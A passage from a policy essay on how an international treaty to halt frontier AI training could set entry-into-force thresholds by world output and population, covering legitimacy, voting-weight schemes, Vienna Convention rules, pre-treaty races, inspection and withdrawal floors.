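Outsiders can also retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that they wouldn't, and proposed changing international trade law to forbid it. A small outsider has little to retaliate with, but the United States or China has a lot. The coalition that satisfies the specimen clause without the United States would depend on American companies for chip designs and much of its cloud computing. The United States could cut off the coalition more easily than the reverse. The coalition's strongest leverage would be ASML's machines, but even those use light sources made in California. China could respond to exclusion by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did to the United States in 2025. That would be risky, because China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor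 supply as the United States, according to Epoch AI.

Better algorithms could undermine the strategy of denying chips to non-parties. By the MIRI researchers' figure, the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a non-party with a tenth of the compute it needs today would have enough in just over two years without acquiring another chip, and one with a hundredth would have enough in a little over four. Chips wearing out would offset this progress only if the country lost two-thirds of its stock every year.

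Those times assume that algorithms keep improving at the present rate. They probably wouldn't if the United States and China had stopped most of the research, and the MIRI team thinks a poor outsider would need many years to catch up by improving algorithms. The team's draft also lets the coalition's technical body lower the limits on training quickly when new methods make smaller runs dangerous, but those limits bind only the parties. If a non-party already had the chips, the coalition would gain a few years and would have to use them to bring that state into the treaty.

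## Whether output and population make a treaty legitimate

Critics will object that nobody gave parties that deny chips to an outsider the right to decide for the rest of the world. If the treaty has a population test, the parties can reply that their governments represent most of the world's people. This reply rests on the claim that rules on a technology that affects everyone are more legitimate when most people live in states that accept them. A treaty among most of the world's governments, or among its richest ones, might not include most of its people.

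Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important AI initiatives, although governments, companies and other bodies have issued hundreds of guides and frameworks. Natorski also finds that states still make the decisive choices in forums that include companies and campaigners. People whose government is absent therefore have few other ways to influence those choices.

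### Validity, representation and acceptance

People who call a treaty legitimate may mean that it is legally valid, that it fairly represents those it affects, or that the public accepts it. A population test is mainly relevant to representation.

A treaty's legal validity depends on the consent of states. Under the Vienna Convention, someone with authority to act for the state must express that consent, and nobody may extract it by threats or force. The size of the state is irrelevant. An AI treaty between Monaco and Tuvalu would bind them as firmly as a treaty among 150 states would bind its parties, so a population test can't make a treaty more valid.

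Public acceptance is a matter of what people actually think and do. Elections, surveys and protests give some evidence of it, but a depositary's table of ratifications gives very little. In 2004, all 25 governments then in the European Union signed a constitution for it. The following year, about 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected the text in referendums. The governments moved most of its contents into the Treaty of Lisbon, which Irish voters rejected in 2008 and approved in 2009. Nobody seriously disputes that the Treaty of Lisbon is valid law, but some voters still resent how it came about. (One of the provisions that survived was a voting rule that counts population.)

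### Who should have a say

Medieval lawyers took from Roman law the maxim that everyone must approve what touches everyone. The modern version, which political philosophers call the all-affected principle, holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Frontier AI fits the principle unusually well, because if a company lost control of a superintelligent system, people in Niger would face the danger along with people in California. A halt would affect them too, by delaying whatever medicines and cheap tutoring the technology might bring.

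The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because almost every decision affects almost everyone a little. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in 2007 that taking it seriously would mean giving everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. A narrower principle gives a say only to the people who must obey a rule, and the Toda Peace Institute relies on it when it complains about coalitions of democracies. But a treaty already satisfies the narrower principle, at least between governments, because only states that ratify have to obey. The case for counting every country's population therefore depends on the broader principle.

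Even the broader principle supports a population test less than it seems to. Having a say usually includes helping to frame the decision, whereas a population test only lets a government accept or refuse a text that others may have written. Guerreschi's assembly, which would weight votes on the text itself, comes closer to meeting the principle.

The principle also applies to what happens without a treaty. A handful of companies now decide how capable the next models will be, without asking the other 8.2 billion people. If states with 64% of the world's population ratified the specimen treaty, it would still not be in force, and those companies would go on deciding. The output test is even harder to defend on this ground because, at market exchange rates, it lets the government of 4.2% of the world's people block the treaty even if all the others want it.

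Many constitutions require large majorities so that a narrow majority can't impose its will on everyone else. That reason is weak for a treaty, because no state has to join. Representation alone seems to justify a population threshold of just over half, so a drafter who wants 65% needs other reasons, such as wider coverage or a better chance that the treaty will survive changes of government.

### One state, one person or one dollar

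Suppose five states must choose a single policy on frontier AI. Iceland, Andorra and San Marino want a halt, India wants licences for large training runs, and the United States wants voluntary standards. (The preferences are invented, but the sizes are real, with output at market exchange rates.)

| Policy | Supporters | Share of states | Share of people | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Iceland, Andorra, San Marino | 60% | Under 0.1% | About 0.1% |
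| Licences | India | 20% | 81% | 11% |
| Voluntary standards | United States | 20% | 19% | 89% |

With one vote per state, the halt wins with the support of about half a million people. Licences win if votes are weighted by population, and voluntary standards win if they are weighted by output. The three rules rest, respectively, on the legal equality of states, the equality of persons, and the view that those with the most capacity should decide.

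The UN General Assembly gives each member state one vote. It decides important questions, such as those on peace and security, by a two-thirds majority and the rest by a simple majority, according to the United Nations' *About the General Assembly*. In an article published by World Federalist Movement – Canada (2017), the American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg calculated that the 65 least populous members, with about 1% of the world's people, could block a two-thirds vote, and that the 129 least populous, with slightly over 8%, could pass one. He acknowledged in earlier work that such blocs are unlikely to form, since small states such as Liechtenstein and Kiribati have little in common.

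In real treaties too, the share of states that have joined can differ from the share of the world's people who live in them. About nine tenths of UN members have ratified the nuclear test ban, but the nine countries that must still ratify it before it takes effect have 47% of the world's population.

### Proposals to count people and money at the UN

Richard Hudson, a journalist who reported on the United Nations for 20 years, proposed combining the three principles in a "Binding Triad". A General Assembly resolution would bind every member if it passed three counts of the same vote. *Binding Triad, Anyone?* (Silva, 1990) describes a two-thirds requirement on each count, with states given one vote each in the first, weighted by population in the second, and weighted by what they pay to the UN in the third. The Assembly could not decide any country's internal affairs and would have no armed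 forces, and the World Court would settle doubts about its powers. Hudson tried out the idea in three weekend sessions with diplomats from UN member states, but governments never adopted it.

The Foreign Service Journal (2006) defends the Triad on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a measure supported by most states, most people and most of those paying the bills would have enough credibility to become binding law. Members would also have a reason to pay on time, because a government that withheld its contribution would lose voting power. The article describes three simple majorities, whereas Silva describes two-thirds majorities.

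Schwartzberg preferred to add the three measures together. The formula that Schwartzberg (2004) proposed in *Revitalizing the United Nations* gives each state a weighted vote of

*W* = (*P* + *C* + *M*) / 3

where *P* is its percentage of the population of all UN members, *C* its percentage of contributions to the regular budget, and *M* its percentage of the membership, which is the same for every state. In 2003 the United States had 4.672% of the population, paid 22% of the budget and was one of 191 members, or 0.524%. Its vote would have been 27.196/3, or about 9.1%. China would have had 7.7%, Japan 7.3%, India 6.0%, and the smallest states 0.17% each.

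This would have cut the combined share of the vote held by 158 of the 191 members from 83% to 38%. Schwartzberg thought they should accept because the Assembly would gain the power to make binding law on a limited range of global matters, which would make their smaller share worth more than the larger one they held. He also expected less bribery, because a large state gains less by buying a small state's vote when that vote has little weight.

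Averaging allows a large score on one measure to make up for a tiny score on another, which separate tests prevent. In the five-state example, with output used in place of budget contributions, the United States would have 43% of the weighted votes, India 37%, and the three small states 20% together. The United States and the small states could win a simple majority with 63% of the votes, although they have only 19% of the people. To prevent this, Schwartzberg proposed that a binding decision should need both two thirds of the weighted votes and the support of states containing a majority of the population of all those voting.

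Later writers have kept the structure but replaced budget contributions with GDP, as in the version described in Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations*. Under that version, *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly* gives Afghanistan 0.344% of the vote and Australia 0.726%, although Afghanistan has more people. Andorra would have half of Afghanistan's vote with about one five-hundredth of its population, because every member also receives an equal share.

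### Two rules in use

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, uses a double majority. A proposal from the European Commission normally passes if at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) support it and those states contain at least 65% of the Union's population. The rule comes from the Treaty of Lisbon and has applied since November 2014. The specimen clause sets the same population threshold, but its other threshold is a share of world output rather than a share of states.

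The treaty also prevents a few large members from blocking a law by themselves. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the Union's population, more than the 35% needed to defeat the population test, but a blocking group must contain at least four states. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this by treating the population test as met whenever fewer than four states have not joined, so that China and India could not block it by themselves. The United States would probably resist applying the same rule to output, because it would lose its veto.

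Governments restructured the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, in 1994 after a dispute over control. Donors preferred votes weighted by contributions, as at the World Bank, and developing countries wanted something closer to the UN system. They compromised on a double majority. To pass a formal vote in the fund's council, a proposal needs the support of 60% of participating states and of states that have provided 60% of total contributions, so neither donors nor recipients can win alone. In practice the council tries to decide by consensus, and the double majority matters mostly because everyone expects it to be used if talks fail.

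The five-state example shows how much depends on the choice of measures. Output again stands in for contributions.

| Rule | Status | What must be met | Smallest group that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding Triad, as Silva describes it | Proposed | Two thirds of states, population and contributions | United States, India and two small states |
| Schwartzberg's formula | Proposed | Two thirds of weighted votes and over half of population | United States and India |
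| EU Council | In use | 55% of states and 65% of population | India and any two others |
| Global Environment Facility | In use | 60% of states and 60% of contributions | United States and any two others |
| Specimen clause | Illustration | 75% of output and 65% of population | United States and India |

All four institutional rules decide what an organisation does, and an outvoted member must usually accept the result. An entry-into-force threshold doesn't impose anything on a state that votes no by refusing to ratify. It therefore needs less justification than a voting rule as far as its own parties are concerned. (The EU still requires unanimity for most decisions on foreign policy, defence and tax, where governments are least willing to lose a vote. A halt to frontier AI might well belong on that list.)

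### A government's ratification and its people's consent

The population test counts every inhabitant of a ratifying state as if they supported the treaty. China's ratification would add 17.2% of the world's people to the total, although Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. This weakens any claim that a population total measures consent.

Democracies have a milder version of the problem. In the United States, 34 senators can defeat a treaty, and the 17 least populous states, with about 7% of Americans, elect that many. If the Senate consented, the depositary would count the whole US population toward the threshold, including people who had voted against every senator in favour.

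Even if every government follows the majority of its own people, the share of world population covered by a treaty's parties can differ widely from the share of people who support it. If states with exactly the required 65% of the world's population ratify, each with the support of just over half its citizens, and nobody elsewhere agrees, the treaty takes effect with the support of about 32.5% of humanity. If states with just under 65% ratify with unanimous support, and just under half the people elsewhere agree, the treaty fails to take effect despite the support of nearly 82.5%. Real cases would fall between these extremes.

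Giving unelected governments no weight would deny even a nominal voice to their citizens, including 1.4 billion people in China. China's government would also have little reason to join a treaty that treated it as unfit to represent them, and someone would have to decide which governments qualified. A better reply to the objection is to claim only that the population test shows how many people live under governments that have accepted the limits. That is useful to know about a treaty on dangerous technology because those governments, elected or not, have the power to shut down data centres.

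Schwartzberg opposed making population the main factor in UN votes partly because a tiny elite from one party decides Chinese policy. Under his formula, countries that Freedom House rated "free" in 2003 would have had 60.7% of the votes, up from 46.1% with one vote each. Much of that gain came from the budget term, because most rich countries were democracies. He suggested giving population more weight as more countries became democratic, eventually using (3*P* + 2*C* + *M*) / 6. The timing matters a good deal because, on the 2003 figures, this later formula would have raised China's share of the votes from 7.7% to 11.1%, above the 9.8% that the United States would then have had.

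His longer-term answer was an assembly that represents people more directly. A summary of his later book, hosted by Xavier University, illustrates the first stage of a world parliamentary assembly with 564 seats allocated by the same three factors. The United States would have 57, China 55 and India 39, while 114 countries would have one each. In the final stage, parliamentarians would sit regardless of nationality. The drafters of an AI treaty can't wait for such an assembly, but they could require each ratifying government to publish the text and hold a recorded vote in its legislature, although this requirement would mean more in some countries than in others.

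### The weight of China and India

China and India together have almost 35% of the world's people, which is more than half of the 65% that the specimen clause requires. Other governments may object that the population test is meant to represent humanity but mostly reflects two Asian powers.

China and India carry great weight in a population threshold because more than a third of humanity lives there. People who accept that everyone should count equally can't object to this merely because it benefits two governments. They have a stronger objection to giving all of a country's weight to its government, since India's 1.46 billion people disagree about AI as much as people elsewhere do.

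Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed an answer to that problem in 1946. In a country of *n* voters who each vote by coin toss, one voter's chance of deciding the result is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. To give citizens of all countries equal influence over an international vote, each country's voting power should therefore be proportional to √*n*. India has 4.2 times as many people as the United States, but under this rule it would have only about twice the voting power. Poland campaigned for square-root weights in the EU Council in 2007, and the other governments refused.

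Using the square root of each state's population would make an AI treaty harder to explain, and the total would no longer show how many people the treaty covers. The method also assumes that people vote independently, which they don't. A threshold based on total population and a minimum number of states is probably better.

### The weight of wealth

At market exchange rates, one American counts about 34 times as much as one Indian in the output test. The ratio falls to about seven at purchasing power parity.

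None of the principles about who should have a say justifies counting a state's output. A rich person does not stand to lose more than a poor one if AI causes a catastrophe. Even if those who bear a rule's costs deserve more influence over it, output is a poor measure of those costs. Halting frontier AI would mainly cost a few companies and their investors, and a country can have a large economy without any of them. Contributions to the Global Environment Facility, by contrast, at least measure money that a state has paid.

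Schwartzberg defended the economic part of his formula on practical grounds, arguing that rich states would not agree to give the General Assembly real powers if poorer and more populous states could regularly outvote them. By his figures, the developing countries in the Group of 77 would have 51.6% of the weighted votes and the rich members of the OECD 40.7%, so neither group could reach two thirds without outside support.

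The output test needs the same kind of defence, because it makes the treaty safer to join but not more representative. Drafters who present it as a principle of fairness will have trouble justifying it to countries such as Nigeria, which have large populations but small shares of world output. The population test makes the treaty easier to accept, because rich states can't bring it into force without governments that represent most of the world's poor.

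### Small and exposed states

A state can be highly exposed to AI and contribute almost nothing toward either threshold. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals crippled its government's computer systems. It would have good reason to fear AI that makes such attacks easier, but it has less than 0.1% of the world's people and a similarly small share of its output. Under the specimen clause, the treaty could take effect with as few as 25 countries, even if the other 168 UN members all objected.

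Adding a minimum number of states would help make the treaty legitimate. The European rule and the Binding Triad both have such a minimum, and it rarely caused much delay in earlier treaties. A requirement of 97 ratifications would mean that a majority of UN members had accepted the text. But it would also restore some of the incentive that Schwartzberg hoped to remove for large states to buy the support of small ones.

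Requiring a minimum number of states doesn't protect any particular state, however, and Costa Rica could still be outside the majority. Exposed states have done better by organising during negotiations. The Alliance of Small Island States, whose 39 members contain less than 1% of the world's people, persuaded governments to include the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement. The islands had that influence without any threshold, because they took part in the negotiations with an agreed position and a strong moral case, and larger governments wanted their support.

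Small states can also share a representative, as in the Global Environment Facility, where groups of countries each choose one council member. An AI treaty could reserve places for such groups on its governing body. For a country with no AI industry, a shared place may matter more than adding a few hundredths of a percentage point to the totals needed for the treaty to take effect.

### What a majority can impose on outsiders

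Meeting the output and population tests gives the parties no authority over a state that hasn't ratified. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its ...". Article 35 adds that a non-party takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Even if every other country ratified an AI treaty, the United States would have no duty under it to stop a training run without ratifying it or accepting that duty in writing.

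A treaty's rules can bind outsiders by becoming customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and regard it as legally required. In 1969 the International Court of Justice refused a request by Denmark and the Netherlands to hold West Germany to a rule for dividing the seabed. The rule came from a convention that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The court accepted that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might turn a rule into general law, but only if the participants included the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

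Representation has some legal value here, but the court did not measure it by population or output. For frontier AI, the specially affected states would surely include the United States and China. If either stayed out of the treaty and objected from the start, the parties would have a weak argument that customary law bound it, whatever share of the world's population they represented.

The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member because states accept its authority when they join. In 2004 it ordered all members to outlaw help for terrorists and other private groups seeking weapons of mass destruction. It could in principle do something similar for AI, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, has a veto.

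Schwartzberg's 2017 proposal would have bypassed that veto. The General Assembly could have declared some resolutions binding if they passed tests of membership and population, and imposed sanctions on any state that disobeyed. He believed this needed no change to the UN Charter. That is hard to accept, because the Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations on most subjects, and a majority can't give itself powers that the members never granted. His earlier plan had a stronger legal basis because it called for a formal amendment. Amendments bind every member once two thirds have ratified, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and each state agreed to that procedure on joining.

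Parties to an AI treaty may still put pressure on outsiders. They can generally refuse to sell outsiders chips or share research with them, subject to their trade agreements, and they could do so without an AI treaty. Ratification by governments representing 65% of the world's people doesn't give the parties the right to inspect an outsider's data centres without permission or to bomb them.

Some would argue that a state building a catastrophically dangerous system has no right to be left alone. That argument depends on the danger, and the size of the coalition adds little to it. If one country were about to release something that would kill everyone, its smallest neighbour would have the same moral claim to defend itself as a coalition of 150 states. Wide membership does make a judgement that a system is dangerous more credible, because an accusation from governments that disagree about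 most other things is harder to dismiss as an excuse for protecting someone's lead in AI.

When the specimen treaty takes effect, up to 2.9 billion people could be living in states that have not joined. The principle that those affected should have a say covers them too. If the parties use that principle to justify the treaty, they should at least let those states attend their meetings, see the evidence and reply before any penalty applies.

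## What binds states before the threshold is met and if coverage later falls

Until the ratifying states together meet both the output and population thresholds, they remain almost as free as states that haven't ratified. This lets governments ratify early without falling behind their rivals, but it also gives AI companies more time to build AI systems.

### The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose

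Before a treaty takes effect, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states that have signed or ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. A state that has only signed is bound until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court. A state that has ratified is bound only as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The convention doesn't define undue delay, so governments that ratified an AI treaty early could argue after several years that they were no longer bound.

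The duty is also narrow. A state that signs a treaty promising to return a painting and then burns the painting has clearly broken Article 18, since nobody can carry out the treaty any more. Training an AI model above the treaty's future limit is different, because the parties could still stop all later training. Publishing a model so dangerous that no later limit could contain it would be much closer to burning the painting.

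AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises on international law, reproduced an earlier draft of the article that covered acts "tending to frustrate" a treaty's object. A race to train larger models before the treaty took effect might well have fallen under that wording, but this is much harder to argue under the final text.

### Applying a treaty early

States can accept stronger duties before a treaty enters into force by applying all or part of it provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. Under Guideline 6 of the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties*, provisional application creates a legally binding obligation. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally for 47 years and governed much of world trade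 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

A treaty that applied its limits on AI provisionally from the day each state ratified would remove the threshold's protection. In the ten-state example with competition, a state that restrained itself alone ended up 10.5 worse off than with no treaty. Provisional application therefore suits duties that put a state at little disadvantage when its rivals haven't joined, such as reporting accidents.

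Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a government can end its provisional application of the treaty by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to become a party. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets no notice period.

### Building ahead of the start date

A freeze preserves whatever lead each state has on the day it begins, so a government that expects a freeze has a reason to speed up beforehand. The naval powers faced this problem in 1921, when they met in Washington to limit battleships. The American plan would have scrapped Japan's new *Mutsu* as unfinished. Japan insisted that the ship was complete and kept it, and the other powers wanted compensation. The resulting treaty, as reproduced in the online archive ibiblio, let the United States finish two battleships and Britain build two new ones, although both had to scrap older ships in return.

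The law of treaties does little to discourage a rush to train large models before a treaty takes effect. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't bind a party in relation to acts that took place before the treaty entered into force for that party, unless a different intention appears in the treaty. A company that finished training a huge model the day before that date would have broken no rule. The treaty could still restrict the company's use of the model after that date.

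Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap held, Chinese developers would match the best American models of signature day seven months later. An AI treaty that entered into force as quickly as the Paris Agreement, in 11 months, would start after China had passed that level, and the American companies would have moved on too. A wait as long as Kyoto's would be about twelve times the present gap. (The seven months are an estimate of the distance between two countries' models, and that distance could change during the wait. They give no indication of when a model becomes dangerous.)

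The reward for rushing depends on how likely the treaty is to take effect. Let *q* be that probability, *v* the value of a month's extra progress if a freeze then preserves it, and *w* its value if there is no treaty. The expected gain from rushing is

*qv* + (1 − *q*)*w*

A lead that lasts for years under a freeze is probably worth more than one that rivals can erase in months, so *v* is probably larger than *w*. The gain from rushing then rises with *q*, the chance that the treaty takes effect, so each new ratification gives developers a stronger reason to hurry. With *v* = 3 and *w* = 1, the gain is 1.5 when that chance is one in four and 2.5 when it is three in four.

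### Reducing the rush

Drafters can counter this incentive by using the date of signature as the treaty's baseline. Once the treaty took effect, companies would have to shut down any model above the limit that they had trained since signature, and chips bought since then would not increase their country's allowance. The treaty would have to state this expressly, because under Article 28 it would otherwise not apply to acts that took place before it took effect. The Kyoto Protocol similarly measured emission limits from 1990, seven years before governments adopted it, so a country could not gain a larger allowance by polluting more in the meantime.

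If the baseline worked perfectly, the term *qv* would disappear and the gain from rushing would be (1 − *q*)*w*. With the same values as before and a three-in-four chance of the treaty taking effect, the gain would fall from 2.5 to 0.25. The baseline wouldn't work perfectly, because engineers can't unlearn what they discovered while training a model, and nobody can recall a model once a company has published it for anyone to download. It also wouldn't restrain a government that expected the treaty to fail.

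A baseline requires a record of what each country had at signature, which is one reason to start transparency duties early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a staged path in which the United States and China would exchange confidential reports on each important system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not the model itself or its algorithms. Reports on serious accidents would be even easier to agree on, because a warning about a failure often helps the country that receives it without helping that country build a better model.

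Even so, transparency can make a race worse, because a government that learns its rival has twice as many chips as it thought may order more. The case for early reporting is stronger if the treaty also has a baseline, because the new chips would then not raise that government's limit when the limits began.

To discourage delay, the treaty could provide that all ratifications lapse if the threshold isn't met within, say, four years. A government that wanted the treaty but hoped another state would ratify in its place would then have to decide before the deadline. The drafters could also make the Article 18 duty last until that date, which would remove the argument over whether entry into force had been unduly delayed. But a government that wanted the treaty to fail would only have to wait, and one that cared about the treaty might doubt that the deadline was final. If ratifying states held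 74% of world output on the last day, they would surely want an extension.

### A two-stage specimen clause

Lighter duties can start at lower levels of coverage, because a party loses less by accepting them while others stay out. The revised specimen clause, also an illustration, could then read as follows.

> The reporting duties enter into force 30 days after the ratifying states account for at least 30% of world output and 30% of world population. The limits on training enter into force 90 days after those states account for at least 75% of world output and 65% of world population, and the inspection body has certified that it can verify the limits. If the conditions for the limits are still unmet four years after signature, all ratifications lapse unless the ratifying states agree to an extension.

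The table applies this clause to the same order of ratification as before. The dates are invented.

| Month | Event | Output total | Population total | What binds the ratifying states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signature, with a record of existing models and chips | 0 | 0 | Article 18 only |
| 10 | European Union members, Japan, United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and India have ratified | 32 | 26 | Article 18 only |
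| 14 | Brazil and Indonesia ratify | 35 | 32 | Reporting, from month 15, for 34 states |
| 20 | United States ratifies | 61 | 36 | Reporting, for 35 states |
| 26 | China ratifies | 78 | 53 | Reporting, for 36 states |
| 34 | The last of six more populous states ratifies | 81 | 66 | Reporting, for 42 states |
| 38 | Inspection body certifies that it is ready | 81 | 66 | Reporting, then limits from month 41 |

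The United States would have to report its companies' training runs for six months before China did, which could make it reluctant to ratify first. It would help if only states that file such reports could read them. China would then have no access to the American reports until it ratified.

Each state ratifies both stages in a single act, so no parliament has to vote again before the limits begin. This commits states more firmly than a plan in which governments start with transparency and promise to negotiate limits later. The drawback is that some governments willing to report accidents may not ratify because they refuse to accept limits. Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, a state can consent to part of a treaty if the text permits it. Drafters could allow states to ratify the reporting duties alone, provided the depositary did not count those states towards the 75% and 65% thresholds.

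The lower stage could also weaken support for the upper one. Ministers who wanted to appear concerned about AI could point to the reports and stop pressing other states to ratify. The four-year expiry makes this less attractive, because the reporting duties would lapse with the rest of the treaty.

### Inspection before limits

The depositary can confirm that a state has ratified, but ratification doesn't show that it complies. Governments had to submit new climate plans under the Paris Agreement by February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had done so by September, according to Finke. A government would have much more to gain from hiding a training run than from missing a paperwork deadline, and the others would fear hidden runs even if nobody was cheating.

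The MIRI draft relies on physical access for this reason. MIRI's researchers argue that inspectors can't verify how chips are being used without first knowing where they are. Remote checks are at an early stage, and where they depend on new software, an owner could avoid them by refusing to install it. The draft would therefore require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors could install monitoring at the largest data centres, while the owners of small clusters would have to move their chips.

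Inspections take time to set up, and if the limits began first, each government would have to trust its rivals until inspectors arrived. The two-stage clause avoids this by delaying the limits until the inspection body is ready. To meet that condition, the body might have to show that every party had declared its large data centres, that inspectors had entered a sample of them, and that the declared chips roughly matched manufacturers' sales records. Reporting duties would supply much of the information it needed, and inspectors could practise by checking the reports.

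Under this condition, a government that had ratified could keep the limits from starting by refusing visas to inspectors, while still claiming to support the treaty. One answer is not to count a state's shares until inspectors have had access. If the United States refused, the treaty would fall below 75% of output at market exchange rates and couldn't start. If China refused in the example above, the count would fall to 64% of output and 49% of population, with the same effect. If a few more states ratified, however, the limits might begin while China was legally a party but had never admitted an inspector. The clause should therefore require access in every state with substantial computing capacity, whatever the totals.

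States with few advanced chips shouldn't need a full inspection before they count toward the threshold. A declaration and the right to check it later would be enough. If the depositary left Nigeria out of the count because inspectors hadn't yet visited Lagos, the population total would drop below 65%, and the treaty's entry into force would be delayed until inspectors had checked a country with very little to inspect.

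Inspectors also need access after the limits begin. In the MIRI draft, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a special inspection. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The draft also lets both countries verify compliance independently through their intelligence services, which might detect a violation but couldn't force a state to admit inspectors.

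### When parties leave

A treaty that needed parties with 75% of world output to take effect doesn't automatically end if their share later falls below that level. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't terminate merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article 55 refers to the number of parties and not to shares, but Article 42 leads to the same result because it allows a treaty to terminate only under its own terms or under the convention.

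If the United States withdrew from the specimen treaty soon after it took effect with the 42 states in the table, the other 41 would hold about 55% of output and 62% of population, below both of the thresholds they had relied on when they joined. They would still have to stop frontier training even though American companies no longer had to.

Each of the 41 could also try to leave. If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, Article 56 would allow this only if the parties had intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw, and would require at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 lets a state withdraw after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks this could apply if a non-party gained a realistic chance of building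 more advanced AI than the parties. But the drafters would have trouble calling that danger unforeseen if they had discussed it, and international courts have been reluctant to accept such claims.

A continuing-coverage clause would release the parties from the limits if their shares of world output and population fell below a stated floor. The original threshold assures a government that ratifies that its rivals will stop when it does. Without the clause, that government could still be bound by the limits after its rivals had resumed.

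The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, and it ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than 16 parties (Article XV, in United Nations, *Genocide Convention*, 2023). It ends on the date the last of those withdrawals takes effect, so the remaining parties are released at the same moment as the state that left. The convention now has more than 150 parties and has never come close to that minimum. Its duty to prevent and punish genocide also doesn't put a state at a disadvantage when others leave, so it is a precedent for the wording of a termination clause more than for its effect.

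### How one exit could release everyone

If the floor equals the level needed for entry into force, and a treaty starts barely above it, almost any large member can end the treaty by withdrawing. The next table removes the example's 42 parties one at a time. The lower floor, 60% of output and 52% of population, is four-fifths of the entry level, the same ratio as in the Genocide Convention.

| Party that leaves | Output left | Population left | Floor of 75% and 65% | Floor of 60% and 52% |
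|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 81 | 63 | All released | Treaty continues |
| All 27 EU members | 63 | 61 | All released | Treaty continues |
| India | 77 | 48 | All released | All released |
| China | 64 | 49 | All released | All released |
| United States | 55 | 62 | All released | All released |

With the higher floor, Nigeria's withdrawal would free American and Chinese companies to resume training, even though the withdrawal itself would hardly affect the race. A government in that position could threaten to leave unless the others paid it. Later ratifications would reduce this danger by raising the totals. The lower floor would immediately take this power from Nigeria but leave India with it, since India has a large population but a small share of the world's AI compute.

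A high floor has one advantage, which is that it keeps in the treaty governments that like it but would prefer others to bear its costs. In the ten-state example with a threshold of eight and competition, each party gets 3.5. A party that leaves gets 7 as a free rider if the other seven continue, but zero if its departure ends the treaty, so with a floor of eight it stays. With a floor of seven, the first state would gain by leaving, and none of the remaining seven would then gain by following it. A high floor fails when a new government dislikes the treaty altogether, because that government can end it for everyone by leaving.

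For an AI treaty, the population floor should probably be low, to limit the power of states with no frontier developers. A separate rule could release the parties if the United States or China left. The shares should stay fixed from the day the treaty takes effect, so that exchange rate changes can't release the parties when no state has left.

### Suspension, grace periods and renegotiation

The Washington treaty on battleships was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any one of its five powers could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended for everybody two years later. Short of ending the treaty, a power that thought a change of circumstances had affected its naval security could ask the others to meet and reconsider the terms (Article XXI, in a copy from the National Library of New Zealand).

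The 1930 London Naval Treaty let its parties respond to outsiders without ending the agreement. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted its limits on smaller warships, but France and Italy did not. Under Article 21, as printed in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, a party that believed an outsider's new ships had materially affected its security could exceed its own limits. It had to tell the other parties about the increase and the reasons for it. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship, and all of them had to consult.

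An AI treaty could copy this by letting a party raise its limit on training after an outsider had trained a larger model, with the others free to follow. This would keep inspections and some restraint in place, whereas a full release would end both. But each party would judge for itself whether it was threatened, so a government looking for an excuse could cite a minor foreign project. The method also suits warships better than AI, because building another cruiser may restore the balance after an outsider builds one, but if an outsider trains a model that its developers might lose control of, training more like it increases the danger.

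Suspension would lift the limits for a time without ending the treaty. The 1936 London Naval Treaty allowed a party at war to suspend its obligations if it considered that the war materially affected its naval defence. If coverage fell below the floor, an AI treaty could suspend only its limits on training, while reporting and inspection continued. Each government would then know whether its rivals had resumed training beyond the limits, and the limits could return without another round of ratifications if the state that left rejoined. Reporting and inspection would be hard to maintain in a serious dispute. Before New START expired, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, and accused the United States of not complying.

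A grace period would keep the limits in place for a short time after coverage fell below the floor, so that other states could join or the departing state could change its mind. The 1936 treaty used a related delay. After the first of certain notices from a party, the other parties had to wait three months before they could depart from their declared building programmes, according to the National Library of New Zealand copy.

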